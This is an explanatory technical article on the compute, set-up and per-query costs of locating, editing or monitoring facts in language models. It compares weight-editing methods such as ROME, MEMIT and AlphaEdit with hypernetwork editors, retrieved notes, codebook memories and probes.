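# What it costs to locate, edit or monitor individual facts in language models, and how the cost grows with their number

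## What a fact, an intervention and its cost are

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training on a large body of text leaves many facts in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For example, a GPT model reliably continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" (Meng et al., *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Some of these facts are wrong, and others go out of date. A developer who wants to correct a fact, add one, or find out what a model has stored has four broad options: compute a change to the weights (an edit), put the fact into the text the model reads, train the model further, or read its internal activity with a small classifier called a probe. The options differ in what they cost and in whether the cost arises before the first fact, with every fact, or each time somebody uses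 the model.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's current vector is called its hidden state. Each layer adds to it the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the final hidden state of the last token. Hidden states and the other intermediate numbers that the model computes are called activations.

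An MLP consists mainly of two weight matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a longer vector, and the second shrinks it again. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (weights), the hidden state holds 1,600 numbers and the longer vector holds 6,400. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a lookup table, with its input vector as the key and its output vector as the value. Most editing methods that first pick out a layer and then edit it change this second matrix.

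A forward pass runs tokens through all the layers to get predictions. A backward pass computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error in those predictions. Training alternates the two and adjusts the weights after each round. Ordinary use needs only forward passes.

### A fact and its prompts

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Malaysia, capital, Kuala Lumpur). Researchers can't look up the triple directly in a model, so they test for it with a prompt that should elicit the object, such as "The capital of Malaysia is". For practical purposes, a model holds the fact if it completes such prompts correctly.

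This makes facts harder to count than it seems. The edits that Meng and colleagues made worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completed "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" did not change the reverse statement, from Seattle to the Space Needle, and changing both took two edits. One item of human knowledge can therefore count as two facts. Each fact also takes several prompts to test. CounterFact, the benchmark of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built, has sixteen prompts per fact: one statement to edit, two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and three openings for free text.

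### One fact, four interventions

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the edit "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore". The statement is deliberately false because a model is unlikely to have favoured it already, so a changed answer must come from the edit.

To make the edit, a program runs text containing "Malaysia" through the model and records the key at the last token of that word. It then searches for a value vector that makes "Singapore" the likely continuation, and changes the MLP matrix so that it maps the key to this value while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. The edit doesn't change the model's size or speed.

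A retrieved note does not change the model's weights. The developer stores the sentence "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore" outside the model, and a search component adds it before any question about Malaysia. Without the note, the model gives its old answer. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts this as model editing too. When comparing costs, it helps to reserve "edit" for a computed change to the weights, because a note uses most of its resources at a different time.

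Further training can mean fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on new documents in which Singapore is the capital, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual form of the reward model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here r is the learned score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the Malaysian example, annotators would mark "Singapore" as better than "Kuala Lumpur", which is an indirect way to supply a name that is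 easy to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a stand-in for goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

A probe monitors a model without changing it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define a probe as a small model trained on the hidden states of the model it monitors. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages these sums over the tokens and compares the score with a threshold. In the Malaysia example, a developer could collect hidden states from many questions about capitals, label each by whether the model then answered correctly, and train the probe on them. The probe might then flag the "Singapore" answer before the model writes it.

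### When an edit counts as a success

Yao and colleagues define the aim of an edit by its scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change. The edited model should give the new answer to inputs within the scope and respond to all others exactly as before. Three measures follow from this definition.

- Efficacy, which Yao and colleagues call reliability, is the success rate on the prompt used for the edit ("The capital of Malaysia is").
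- Generalisation is the success rate on paraphrases ("Malaysia's capital city is called").
- Locality, or specificity, is the rate at which unrelated answers stay the same ("The capital of Thailand is").

Any one of these three scores can mislead on its own. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on CounterFact statements, efficacy reached 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but the model still answered only 10.3% of the neighbourhood prompts correctly. It had learned to give the new object for nearly every prompt. CounterFact combines the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, in this case to 25.5. The choice of unrelated prompts also matters. CounterFact draws them from subjects close to the edited one, so if an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the unrelated prompts are about other things in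 Seattle. Meng and colleagues found that an older benchmark, zsRE, detected damage poorly because it draws its unrelated prompts from any subject.

The meaning of "success rate" also varies. On CounterFact, an edit passes if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. An edit from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore would pass if the model gave Singapore 2% and Kuala Lumpur 1%, though the model would probably say something else. Other tests ask for the answer itself but use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it produces the later ones. If the target is "Kuala Lumpur", the test supplies "Kuala" before asking for the rest. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without teacher forcing. The editor AlphaEdit scored 96.2% for efficacy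 with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it, and UltraEdit fell from 89.9% to 58.5%. The unedited model already scored 45.7% with teacher forcing.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, changed more of the test at once. They put instructions before the question, let the model generate freely until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the answer. Average efficacy on their question set dropped from 95.6% to 38.9%. On these figures, the cost per successful edit could differ by a factor of more than two depending on the test, so a cost per edit means little unless the test is also given.

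### Single, batch and sequential editing

Many published scores are measured on a model that holds exactly one edit. In the default procedure, as Yao and colleagues describe it, researchers edit one fact, test the model, and undo the edit before going on to the next fact. Running a thousand such trials doesn't measure how a model performs with a thousand edits in it.

Batch editing writes many facts in a single weight update. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, applies updates one after another, each to the model produced by the previous update. The two can be combined. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) includes a test with 500 sequential updates of ten facts each.

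Batch and sequential editing can give very different results for the same facts. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that batch editing still works on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 10,000 facts, while two sequential editors had failed after 2,000. Batch editing includes all the new keys in one calculation and solves for a single change that suits them all. A simple sequential editor computes each change without accounting for earlier edits, so it can overwrite them. Liu and colleagues also derive a sequential rule that keeps a running summary of all earlier keys, and prove that it reaches the same solution as batch editing, apart from rounding errors. The failures are therefore not caused simply by adding facts one at a time. The practical difficulty with batch editing is that it needs all the facts at the start, while news arrives over time.

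### The cost equation

The expenses of all four interventions fit one equation:

total = S + N·m + Q·r + human hours

S is the set-up cost, which a developer incurs once per model before handling the first fact. N is the number of facts, and m is the cost that each one adds. Q is the number of later queries to the model, and r is the cost that the intervention adds to each query. Human hours are counted separately because converting them into GPU time requires a wage and a rental price. They often grow with N too, since somebody has to write and check each fact.

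| Intervention | Set-up (S) | Per fact (m) | Per query (r) | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Statistics on the model's ordinary keys, or training a second network that produces edits | Computing the weight change | None | Writing requests, checking for side effects |
| Retrieved note | A store and a search component | Saving a sentence | Searching, and reading the extra tokens | Keeping the notes correct |
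| Further training | Preparing data; for RLHF, a reward model | More text or comparisons to train on | None | Writing documents, comparing answers |
| Probe | Collecting activations, fitting the classifier | New labels, if the probe does not already cover the fact | A small calculation | Labelling examples |

The equation treats m as constant, which is wrong if the thousandth edit needs more repair work than the first, and it leaves out damage to the model's other abilities.

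Amortising a set-up cost means spreading it over everything that later uses it. Suppose an editor needs 36,000 seconds (ten hours) of GPU time for set-up and 10 seconds per fact. Editing one fact then takes 36,010 seconds. Editing a hundred takes 37,000 seconds, or 370 per fact, and editing ten thousand takes 136,000, or 13.6 per fact. A paper that reports "10 seconds per edit" gives m correctly but leaves out the set-up time, which is nearly all the GPU time a developer would need to edit one fact.

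Suppose that a system of notes needs no set-up, takes 1 second per fact and adds 0.01 seconds to every query. For a hundred facts and Q queries, it takes 100 + 0.01Q seconds. This is less time than the editor takes below 3.69 million queries, and more time above that. Which method takes less time depends on N and Q, which vary with the developer's situation.

Real set-up costs can be about this large. Gupta and colleagues report that the standard preparation for editing GPT-J takes 36 hours on one GPU, which they then reduce. Each new model needs its own preparation, so a developer who replaces the model every few months has only those months to spread the cost over. Probes also have set-up costs. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), generating the model's answers takes the most computation. This is done once for each pair of model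 and dataset, and many probes can then reuse the stored activations.

### Counting operations instead of seconds

For a model with P parameters, a forward pass takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token, and training takes about 6P. This rule of thumb goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The forward pass takes about 2P operations because it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, explains that the other 4P in training come from the backward pass, which computes gradients for the weights and for the inputs to each layer. Each of these two computations takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

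P leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. The rule also ignores the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, for a transformer of standard proportions, this part equals the 2P term when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the size of the hidden state, or about 49,000 tokens for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The rule is therefore accurate enough for a one-line note but seriously underestimates the compute needed for a context filled with documents.

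The rule lets us compare different kinds of intervention. The standard preparation for editing GPT-J passes 44 million tokens through the model for each layer to be edited. At 2 × 6 billion operations per token, this takes about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per layer, as much as training the same model on about 15 million tokens. Reading a 50-token note takes GPT-J 6 × 10¹¹ operations each time, so 880,000 readings use as much compute as preparing one layer, unless the serving software stores and reuses the computation for the note.

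A linear probe, by contrast, needs only about 8,200 operations to read a single hidden state of 4,096 numbers. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes with a separate monitoring model of 7 billion parameters. A model of that size needs about 7 × 10¹² operations to read an exchange of 500 tokens. The probe needs so few operations because the main model has already computed the hidden state while answering.

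Most editing papers report time in seconds, which isn't directly comparable across different GPUs. Gupta and colleagues took about six hours per layer to prepare GPT-J on an NVIDIA A6000. If each pass runs through the whole model, the GPU sustained about 2.4 × 10¹³ operations per second. A machine running ten times as fast would take 36 minutes per layer with the same method. Even on one GPU, the time also depends on numerical precision, the number of prompts processed together and the quality of the code. To use a common scale, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) calculates its training compute from the 6P rule instead of timing its GPUs.

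Operation counts omit the time a machine spends moving data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that loading saved activations from disk into memory takes longer than the arithmetic that prepares them for a probe. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long texts took over ten times the resources for similar results, which they attribute to memory bandwidth. A fair comparison of two methods needs both their operation counts and their timings on the same machine.

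## The case for writing facts into the weights

Retraining a large model seems too expensive a way to correct a few facts. Locate-then-edit methods instead compute a change to the weights. The user supplies one sentence per fact, the edit takes a few seconds on a GPU, and later queries cost no more to run than before. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with CounterFact, takes about two seconds per fact for GPT-2 XL on one NVIDIA A6000.

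In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT, and demonstrated two possible uses. After the US elections of 8 November 2022, they wrote the winners of the House, Senate and governors' races into GPT-J, using results available before 14 November. The edited model then gave the new name a higher probability than the old one on every edited prompt and on 94% of paraphrases. They also edited in the constellations of 289 stars from WikiData, a public database. GPT-J gave the correct constellation for 53% of these stars before the edit and 86% after it. In both cases the requests were simple subject-relation-object triples, so nobody had to write training documents or compare answers. The GPT-J experiments needed only a single GPU with 48 GB of memory.

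The few seconds per fact are m in the cost equation. The set-up cost S is the computation needed to produce a file, and it is easier to overlook because researchers do it once and then reuse the file.

### How ROME inserts one fact

ROME changes W, the second matrix of one MLP. To insert "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore", it first computes a key for Malaysia. It generates twenty short random texts, adds "Malaysia" to the end of each, runs them through the model and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name. When Meng and colleagues left out the random texts, ROME's combined score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

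Finding the value takes more work. The program holds all the weights fixed and replaces W's output at that token with a trial vector. It then adjusts the vector by gradient descent, for at most twenty rounds, to make "Singapore" more probable as the next word. The error it minimizes also includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Malaysia is a", so that the model still treats Malaysia as a country.

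This search accounts for most of the compute per fact. Twenty prompts of 13 or 14 tokens each total about 270 tokens. Each round runs a forward pass and computes gradients for the layer inputs but not for the weights, which takes 4P operations per token for a model with P parameters. Twenty rounds therefore take about 21,600P operations, as much compute as the model would use to read a 50-token note 216 times.

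ROME then changes W by an amount Δ, so that the key k produces exactly the new value v:

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, and C is the key covariance matrix, the average of kkᵀ over the keys from ordinary text. The factor v − Wk is the required change in the output. The rest of the formula distributes that change across the key's coordinates.

A toy example with two coordinates shows what C does. Suppose that in ordinary text the first number of a key is typically about 10 in size and the second about 1, with no correlation between them. C then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that the edit must raise the output for the key (1, 1) by 1. Adding 0.5 to each of the two weights would do this, but it would also shift the output for an ordinary key (10, 0) by 5. The formula instead adds 0.01 to the first weight and 0.99 to the second,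 which has less effect on ordinary text because the second number is usually small. The output for (1, 1) still rises by 1, while the output for (10, 0) shifts by only 0.1.

### How MEMIT inserts many facts

MEMIT spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For a batch of N facts, it works as follows.

1. Once per model, the program runs ordinary text through the unedited model and computes C for every layer that it will edit.
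2. Once per fact, it searches by gradient descent for a hidden state at the last edited layer that makes the new object likely. In GPT-J the search takes 25 rounds, and the change to the hidden state may not exceed three quarters of that state's original size.
3. At the lowest edited layer, it runs every request through the model and reads off each fact's key. It then measures how far the hidden state at the last edited layer still is from its target, and assigns this layer a share of the gap. With six layers to go, the share is a sixth.
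4. Once per batch at each layer, it places the N keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the N wanted outputs as the columns of V. It solves for Δ and adds the result to W.
5. It moves up one layer and repeats steps 3 and 4 with the weights edited so far, this time assigning a fifth of the remaining gap, then a quarter, until the last layer takes all that is left.

The calculation in step 4 weighs two aims against each other. The new keys should produce the wanted outputs, and the keys of ordinary text should go on producing their old ones. MEMIT minimises the sum of squared misses on the new keys plus λ times the average squared change on ordinary keys. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives λΔC = (V − WK − ΔK)Kᵀ. Collecting the terms that contain Δ then gives the closed form:

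Δ = (V − WK) Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

λ sets how much weight the edit gives to ordinary text relative to the new facts. Since C is an average over ordinary keys, the usual λ of 15,000 gives ordinary text the weight of 15,000 keys, against N for the new facts. Meng and colleagues found that a higher λ protects unrelated answers and fluency but lowers efficacy and generalisation, with the best overall score near 10,000.

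A λ of 15,000 makes sense for a single fact. Within one layer, the update closes a share q/(λ + q) of the gap, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. For keys drawn from ordinary text, q averages d_k, the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. At this λ, the update would close about half the gap for a typical key, and more for the key of an unusual name.

Developers have to choose λ again for each model. It was 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 for a LLaMA model. Finding a good value takes trial edits and evaluations. These belong in S, but published timings of edits usually start after developers have chosen λ.

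The search in step 2 took about 2.4 seconds per fact in a large run on GPT-J. The program handled the facts one at a time, but the searches don't depend on each other, so running many at once could shorten the total time. ROME can't do this when it applies edits in sequence, because each search has to start from the weights left by the previous edit.

### ROME and MEMIT as versions of one method

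Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that ROME and MEMIT minimise the same disturbance to ordinary outputs, but ROME requires the new key to produce exactly its value, while MEMIT allows a small error. Spreading the change over layers is a separate technique that either method could use. To compare the two fairly, they switched it off and made 1,000 single edits with each method. On GPT-J, both had a combined score of 92.34 (for ROME they used a later, more stable version). On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 91.69 and MEMIT 90.86.

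They then derived the version that was missing, which handles a batch but insists on exact values. They named it EMMET:

Δ = (V − WK) (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

With one fact, K is a single column, the middle factor is an ordinary number, and the formula becomes ROME's. A standard matrix identity also puts MEMIT into nearly the same form:

Δ = (V − WK) (KᵀC⁻¹K + λI)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

The two formulas differ only in the term λI, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues found that inverting KᵀC⁻¹K magnified rounding errors, so they added 0.1 times the identity matrix. EMMET as they ran it therefore has the algebraic form of MEMIT with λ = 0.1. This helps explain why the two perform so similarly in their tests, with batches of up to 10,000 facts.

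The rewritten formula also suggests a way to reduce computation for small batches. In its usual form, MEMIT inverts a matrix with d_k rows and columns at every layer for every batch. With the rewritten formula, a program can invert C once per model, after which each batch requires only the inverse of an N × N matrix. For a developer who makes ten edits a week, this would move part of the computation from each batch to the initial set-up.

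### What the covariance matrix costs

Computing C accounts for almost all of S. In their work on precomputation, Gupta and colleagues report that processing the standard 44 million tokens for one layer takes six hours for GPT-J on one A6000, about 1.5 hours for GPT-2 XL and eight hours for Llama-2-7B. GPT-J takes 36 hours in total because six layers are edited, and Llama-2-7B takes about 40. Larger models take proportionally longer.

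Published descriptions of the sample differ. Meng and colleagues describe ROME's sample as 100,000 key vectors. Processing so few tokens would take under a minute at the speed Gupta and colleagues measured for GPT-J. The MEMIT paper mentions 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text but doesn't give their length. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of which text should supply the covariance, used 100,000 Wikipedia articles, totalling about 54.8 million tokens. A "sample" is most likely an article, since 100,000 articles of 440 tokens make 44 million tokens.

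Some of the 36 hours may be unnecessary even at that sample size. The keys for all six layers come from the same unedited model, so a single pass over the text could collect them all. Updating C for one more GPT-J layer takes about 5 × 10⁸ operations per token, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁰ for the forward pass. Kwon and colleagues read the keys of all their edited layers from the same text and report about 15 minutes per model on one A100, a faster GPU.

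The result is a file of about 1 GB per layer for GPT-J. It depends only on the model and the text, so one team can compute it and publish it for everyone who edits that model. A developer with a private or newly fine-tuned model has to compute it from scratch.

### How few keys are enough

Gupta and colleagues asked how far a developer could shrink the sample. MEMIT needs the inverse of λC + KKᵀ, and that sets a lower limit. Take any vector u with d_k entries. Multiplying the matrix by u on both sides gives

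uᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)u = λ · average of (k₀·u)² + sum of (k·u)²

where k₀ runs over the sampled keys and k over the keys being edited. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it equals zero only if u is at right angles to every key. If there is such a u (other than the zero vector), the matrix has no inverse, and if there is none, it has one. The keys therefore have to cover all d_k dimensions, and for that at least d_k of them must be independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. When a batch contains one edit, the edited key supplies one dimension and the sample must supply the other d_k − 1. That is 6,399 keys for GPT-2 XL and 16,383 for GPT-J.

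In the toy example, C would be useless by itself if every key in the sample text had zero as its second number. An editor could then change the second weight by any amount without affecting any of those keys, so the calculation could not determine which change to make.

When Gupta and colleagues tried the bare minimum number of sampled keys, editing scores dropped, and for Llama-2-7B the matrix sometimes had no inverse because the keys weren't all independent. Even when an inverse exists, a sample this small probably gives a poor estimate of C. If hardly any sampled keys use a certain direction, C will put almost no penalty on changes in that direction, and the edit will change the weights too much there.

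A slightly larger sample removed most of the problem. For GPT-J, twice the minimum (about 33,000 tokens, less than 0.08% of the original 44 million) gave nearly the same scores as the full sample in batches of 1 to 1,024 facts. For Llama-2-7B, EMMET stayed within 95% of its full-sample score at twice the minimum, but MEMIT needed more tokens for small batches. In batches of fewer than ten facts, MEMIT also needed a small extra term to make the matrix invertible. At ten times the minimum, about 0.25% of the original tokens, both methods came reliably close to their full-sample scores. Gupta and colleagues recommend this multiple in general.

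With twice the minimum, preparing one layer of GPT-J takes as much compute as reading a 50-token note about 660 times, down from 880,000. This is roughly the compute that ROME's search for a value would use on three facts, and ten times the minimum corresponds to about fifteen facts. The preparation is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to editing a handful of facts.

The tests behind this saving were narrow, however. Gupta and colleagues made single and batch edits, scored them on CounterFact, and left sequential editing to future work. They did not check whether using a smaller sample harms the model's other abilities, such as arithmetic, which CounterFact does not test.

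### Which text supplies the keys

Arithmetic is in fact where the choice of text turned out to matter, and it mattered a great deal for AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT. AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's compromise between old and new outputs with a prohibition. It splits C into its eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of keys, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much ordinary text uses that direction. It keeps only the directions with an eigenvalue of zero and builds from them a projection matrix Π, which removes everything else from a vector. The update is

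Δ = (V − WK) KᵀΠ (KₚKₚᵀΠ + KKᵀΠ + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. For any ordinary key k₀ in the sample, Πk₀ = 0, and it follows that Δk₀ = 0. The output for that key doesn't change at all. Real samples leave few directions completely unused, so in practice a program treats eigenvalues below some threshold as zero, and the guarantee becomes approximate. The threshold is another setting to choose for each model.

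This protection covers only what the sample contains. Wikipedia has very little program code or worked arithmetic, so directions that the model needs for those tasks can look unused, and AlphaEdit will write new facts into them. Kwon and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits. With C computed from Wikipedia, the edited model solved 10.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. With C computed from text that the model had written itself, it solved 79.9%. When they applied the edits in sequence, the scores after 5,000 edits were 0.2% with Wikipedia and 56.6% with the model's own text. Scores on general-knowledge questions stayed near their original level even with the Wikipedia covariance, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

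Their recipe, Moir, has the model generate 100,000 texts, each continuing from one randomly chosen token for up to 256 tokens. They use a random token because a chat model that starts from its usual opening marker tends to produce assistant phrases such as "Certainly!", which cover only a small part of what it can do. In tests on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one random token preserved other abilities better than the opening marker did, with an average score of 0.607 against 0.544 across four batch sizes. Two, three or four random tokens did slightly worse than one. Generating the text takes about two hours per model, in addition to the 15-minute pass to compute C.

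Sample size doesn't explain the result. For Qwen3-8B, the self-written text came to about 25 million tokens, less than half the Wikipedia sample. An experiment on OLMo-2, whose training data is public, supports this. Kwon and colleagues computed the covariance C from 100,000 tokens of each of five kinds of text and weighted the results to match the model's training mixture, which was 95.4% web pages. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the GSM8K score was 48.5% with this covariance, compared with 35.2% with the Wikipedia one. The better covariance used half a million tokens, about 1% of the Wikipedia sample. Each kind of text supplied about nine times d_k tokens, close to the multiple that Gupta and colleagues recommend. A small sample may be enough if it contains the right text, although nobody in these studies varied size and content together.

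The code results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. After the edits, OLMo-2 solved 14.0% of the programming tasks in HumanEval with the Wikipedia covariance and 23.8% with the training mixture. But a different copy of Wikipedia, from a cleaned-up collection called Dolma, gave 23.2%, so changing the copy of Wikipedia was enough to produce nearly all of the gain. For maths, the Dolma copy reached only 37.8%, so the kind of text does seem to matter there. The training mixture also lowered the score on paraphrases of the edited facts from 44.3% to 38.6%.

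Kwon and colleagues tested two editors on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the pattern holds at 70 billion. They also warn that if heavy RLHF has made a model's answers very uniform, the text it writes might be too narrow to protect its rarer skills. Still, the size of the gap on Qwen3-8B suggests that a developer who saves 36 hours on the covariance should use some of that time to choose the text.

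### Editors that train a second network

Hypernetwork editors use a second network, the hypernetwork, to turn an edit request into a weight change. Developers train the hypernetwork in advance on thousands of example edits, after which each new edit takes very little time. These editors need no covariance matrix, because the hypernetwork learns during training which changes leave other answers unchanged.

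The second MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 6,400 weights, about 10 million, and a hypernetwork that output a change for each one would be enormous. MEND, a hypernetwork editor from 2021, avoids this by using the structure of gradients. When a model processes one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the input u to the matrix, and the gradient δ of the error with respect to the matrix's output. For the GPT-2 XL matrix, the two vectors contain 8,000 numbers in total. MEND computes them for the requested fact with an ordinary backward pass, and its hypernetwork turns them into two altered vectors whose product is the weight change. In effect, MEND computes a fine-tuning step and corrects it before applying it.

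Meng and colleagues estimate that hypernetworks take about a tenth of a second per edit on GPT-2 XL, compared with two seconds for ROME, but need hours to days of training first. In 2023, Yao and colleagues measured training times on three V100 GPUs, already an old type by then. MEND, a hypernetwork, took over 7 hours. SERAC, which leaves the original weights alone and sends questions about edited facts through separate parameters, took over 36 hours. These times are specific to the models and hardware of that period, but they give an idea of the proportions. If MEND saves 1.9 seconds per edit over ROME, it takes about 13,000 edits to make up for 7 hours of training, assuming that ROME's covariance takes only seconds to compute.

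Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, report that hypernetwork editors such as MEND tend to fail after around 100 sequential edits to the same model. They fail because the hypernetwork learns from gradients of the original model, and every edit moves the model further from that original.

The hypernetwork also works best on the kind of edit it was trained on. In the ROME experiments, MEND had an efficacy of 75.9% on zsRE questions when trained on general Wikipedia text, and 99.4% when trained on zsRE itself. A developer therefore needs example edits that resemble the future ones, each with a paraphrase to test generalisation and an unrelated question to test locality. Collecting these examples is set-up work that GPU hours don't include.

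MALMEN, from 2024, adapts the idea to large batches. MEND adds up the changes for individual facts, which can cancel or distort each other. MALMEN instead solves a least-squares problem to find the single weight change that best matches the hypernetwork's targets for each fact. The solution has the same general form as MEMIT's. MALMEN also runs the hypernetwork and the language model separately, so they don't both have to process the whole batch in memory at once.

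RLEdit, the method of Li and colleagues, tackles sequential editing by training the hypernetwork on sequences. During training it edits a model with one fact after another, and each request comes with the gradients of the model as it stands at that moment. The hypernetwork therefore learns to edit models that already contain edits. After every step the program computes a score with four parts:

- how probable the new answer has become on rephrased prompts;
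- how far the answers to unrelated questions have moved from those of the original model;
- how well the last few edits have survived, with less weight on older ones;
- how large the weight change was.

Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the hypernetwork as the agent, the weight change as its action and the score as its reward. A program calculates the reward from the text of the facts, without human feedback. The comparison is rather loose, since training differentiates the total score of a sequence directly and adjusts the hypernetwork by gradient descent. The important change is that the hypernetwork is trained on the score for a whole sequence of edits rather than for a single edit. Li and colleagues report that it still works after 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each.

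UltraEdit also needs no second network. For each request, it runs one forward and one backward pass and keeps the same two quantities as MEND, the hidden state that enters the matrix and the gradient at its output. It rescales them using running statistics over all requests so far, then solves for the weight change in a single least-squares step. It needs no training, covariance file or repeated search for a value. For a ten-token request, the two passes take about 40P operations, compared with 21,600P for ROME's search.

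Because UltraEdit does so little computation, it has less information to use. MEMIT and AlphaEdit get the directions that ordinary text uses from C, and MEND learned something similar in training. UltraEdit has only running statistics on the edit requests, which don't cover the rest of what the model does. This may partly explain why it scored lower than AlphaEdit when Gu and colleagues tested both without teacher forcing. By their scores, a developer would need about a third more attempts with UltraEdit for the same number of successful edits, which is a small disadvantage if computing time is the main concern and a larger one if somebody has to check each result by hand.

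## The case for keeping facts outside the weights

A developer can also keep new facts in a store outside the model instead of changing its weights. Supporters argue that adding a fact takes almost no resources, that deleting its entry undoes the addition, and that the model keeps its other abilities because its weights never change.

### Notes as text

A system that retrieves stored notes is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) store each fact as a question with its answer. A small network, the embedding model, turns each stored question into a vector, and questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the program embeds it too, finds the two closest entries and adds both to the prompt.

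Their embedding model has about 110 million parameters, so embedding one short question takes around 3 billion operations. A MEMIT edit to a model with 7 billion parameters takes tens of thousands of times more. Each vector holds 768 numbers, and half a million vectors fill about 1.6 GB. An index groups similar vectors, so the program doesn't have to compare each question with all of them.

A developer can undo a text note by deleting it. Subtracting the stored weight change also undoes a weight edit, but any later edits were computed with that change in place. A developer who switches to a new model keeps the notes, but has to repeat every weight edit and the preparation for it.

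### Memories inside the network

GRACE, a method from 2023, stores activations instead of text. The developer attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the activation that reached this layer when the model read the edit prompt;
- a value, which is a replacement output that gradient descent has tuned until the model gives the new answer;
- a radius around the key.

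GRACE measures the distance from a question's activation to the stored keys. If the activation lies within the nearest key's radius, the layer outputs that key's stored value. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. If a new edit falls within the radius of an entry with a different answer, GRACE shrinks that radius to keep the two entries separate.

If keys and values have 4,096 numbers each, comparing a question with one key takes about 8,200 operations. A codebook of a thousand facts adds about 8 million operations, negligible compared with the 16 billion that a model with 8 billion parameters performs per token. But adding a fact takes more computation than saving a sentence, because GRACE has to search for a value much as ROME does.

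GRACE handles paraphrases poorly. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using facts from the zsRE benchmark. The model answered 60.3% of the edit prompts correctly but only 2.7% of the paraphrases, compared with 2.4% before any edits. A reworded question evidently produces an activation outside the radius. The narrow radius also protects unrelated answers, all of which stayed the same, word for word, in a separate check.

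SERAC stores its edits as text and adds two trained networks, a scope classifier and a language model smaller than the original. The classifier estimates whether a question falls under any stored edit. If it does, the smaller model answers, with the edit placed before the question. Otherwise the original model answers. The classifier has more edits to check as facts accumulate, and the smaller model's ability limits the quality of answers about edited facts. Training the two networks beforehand took over 36 hours in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

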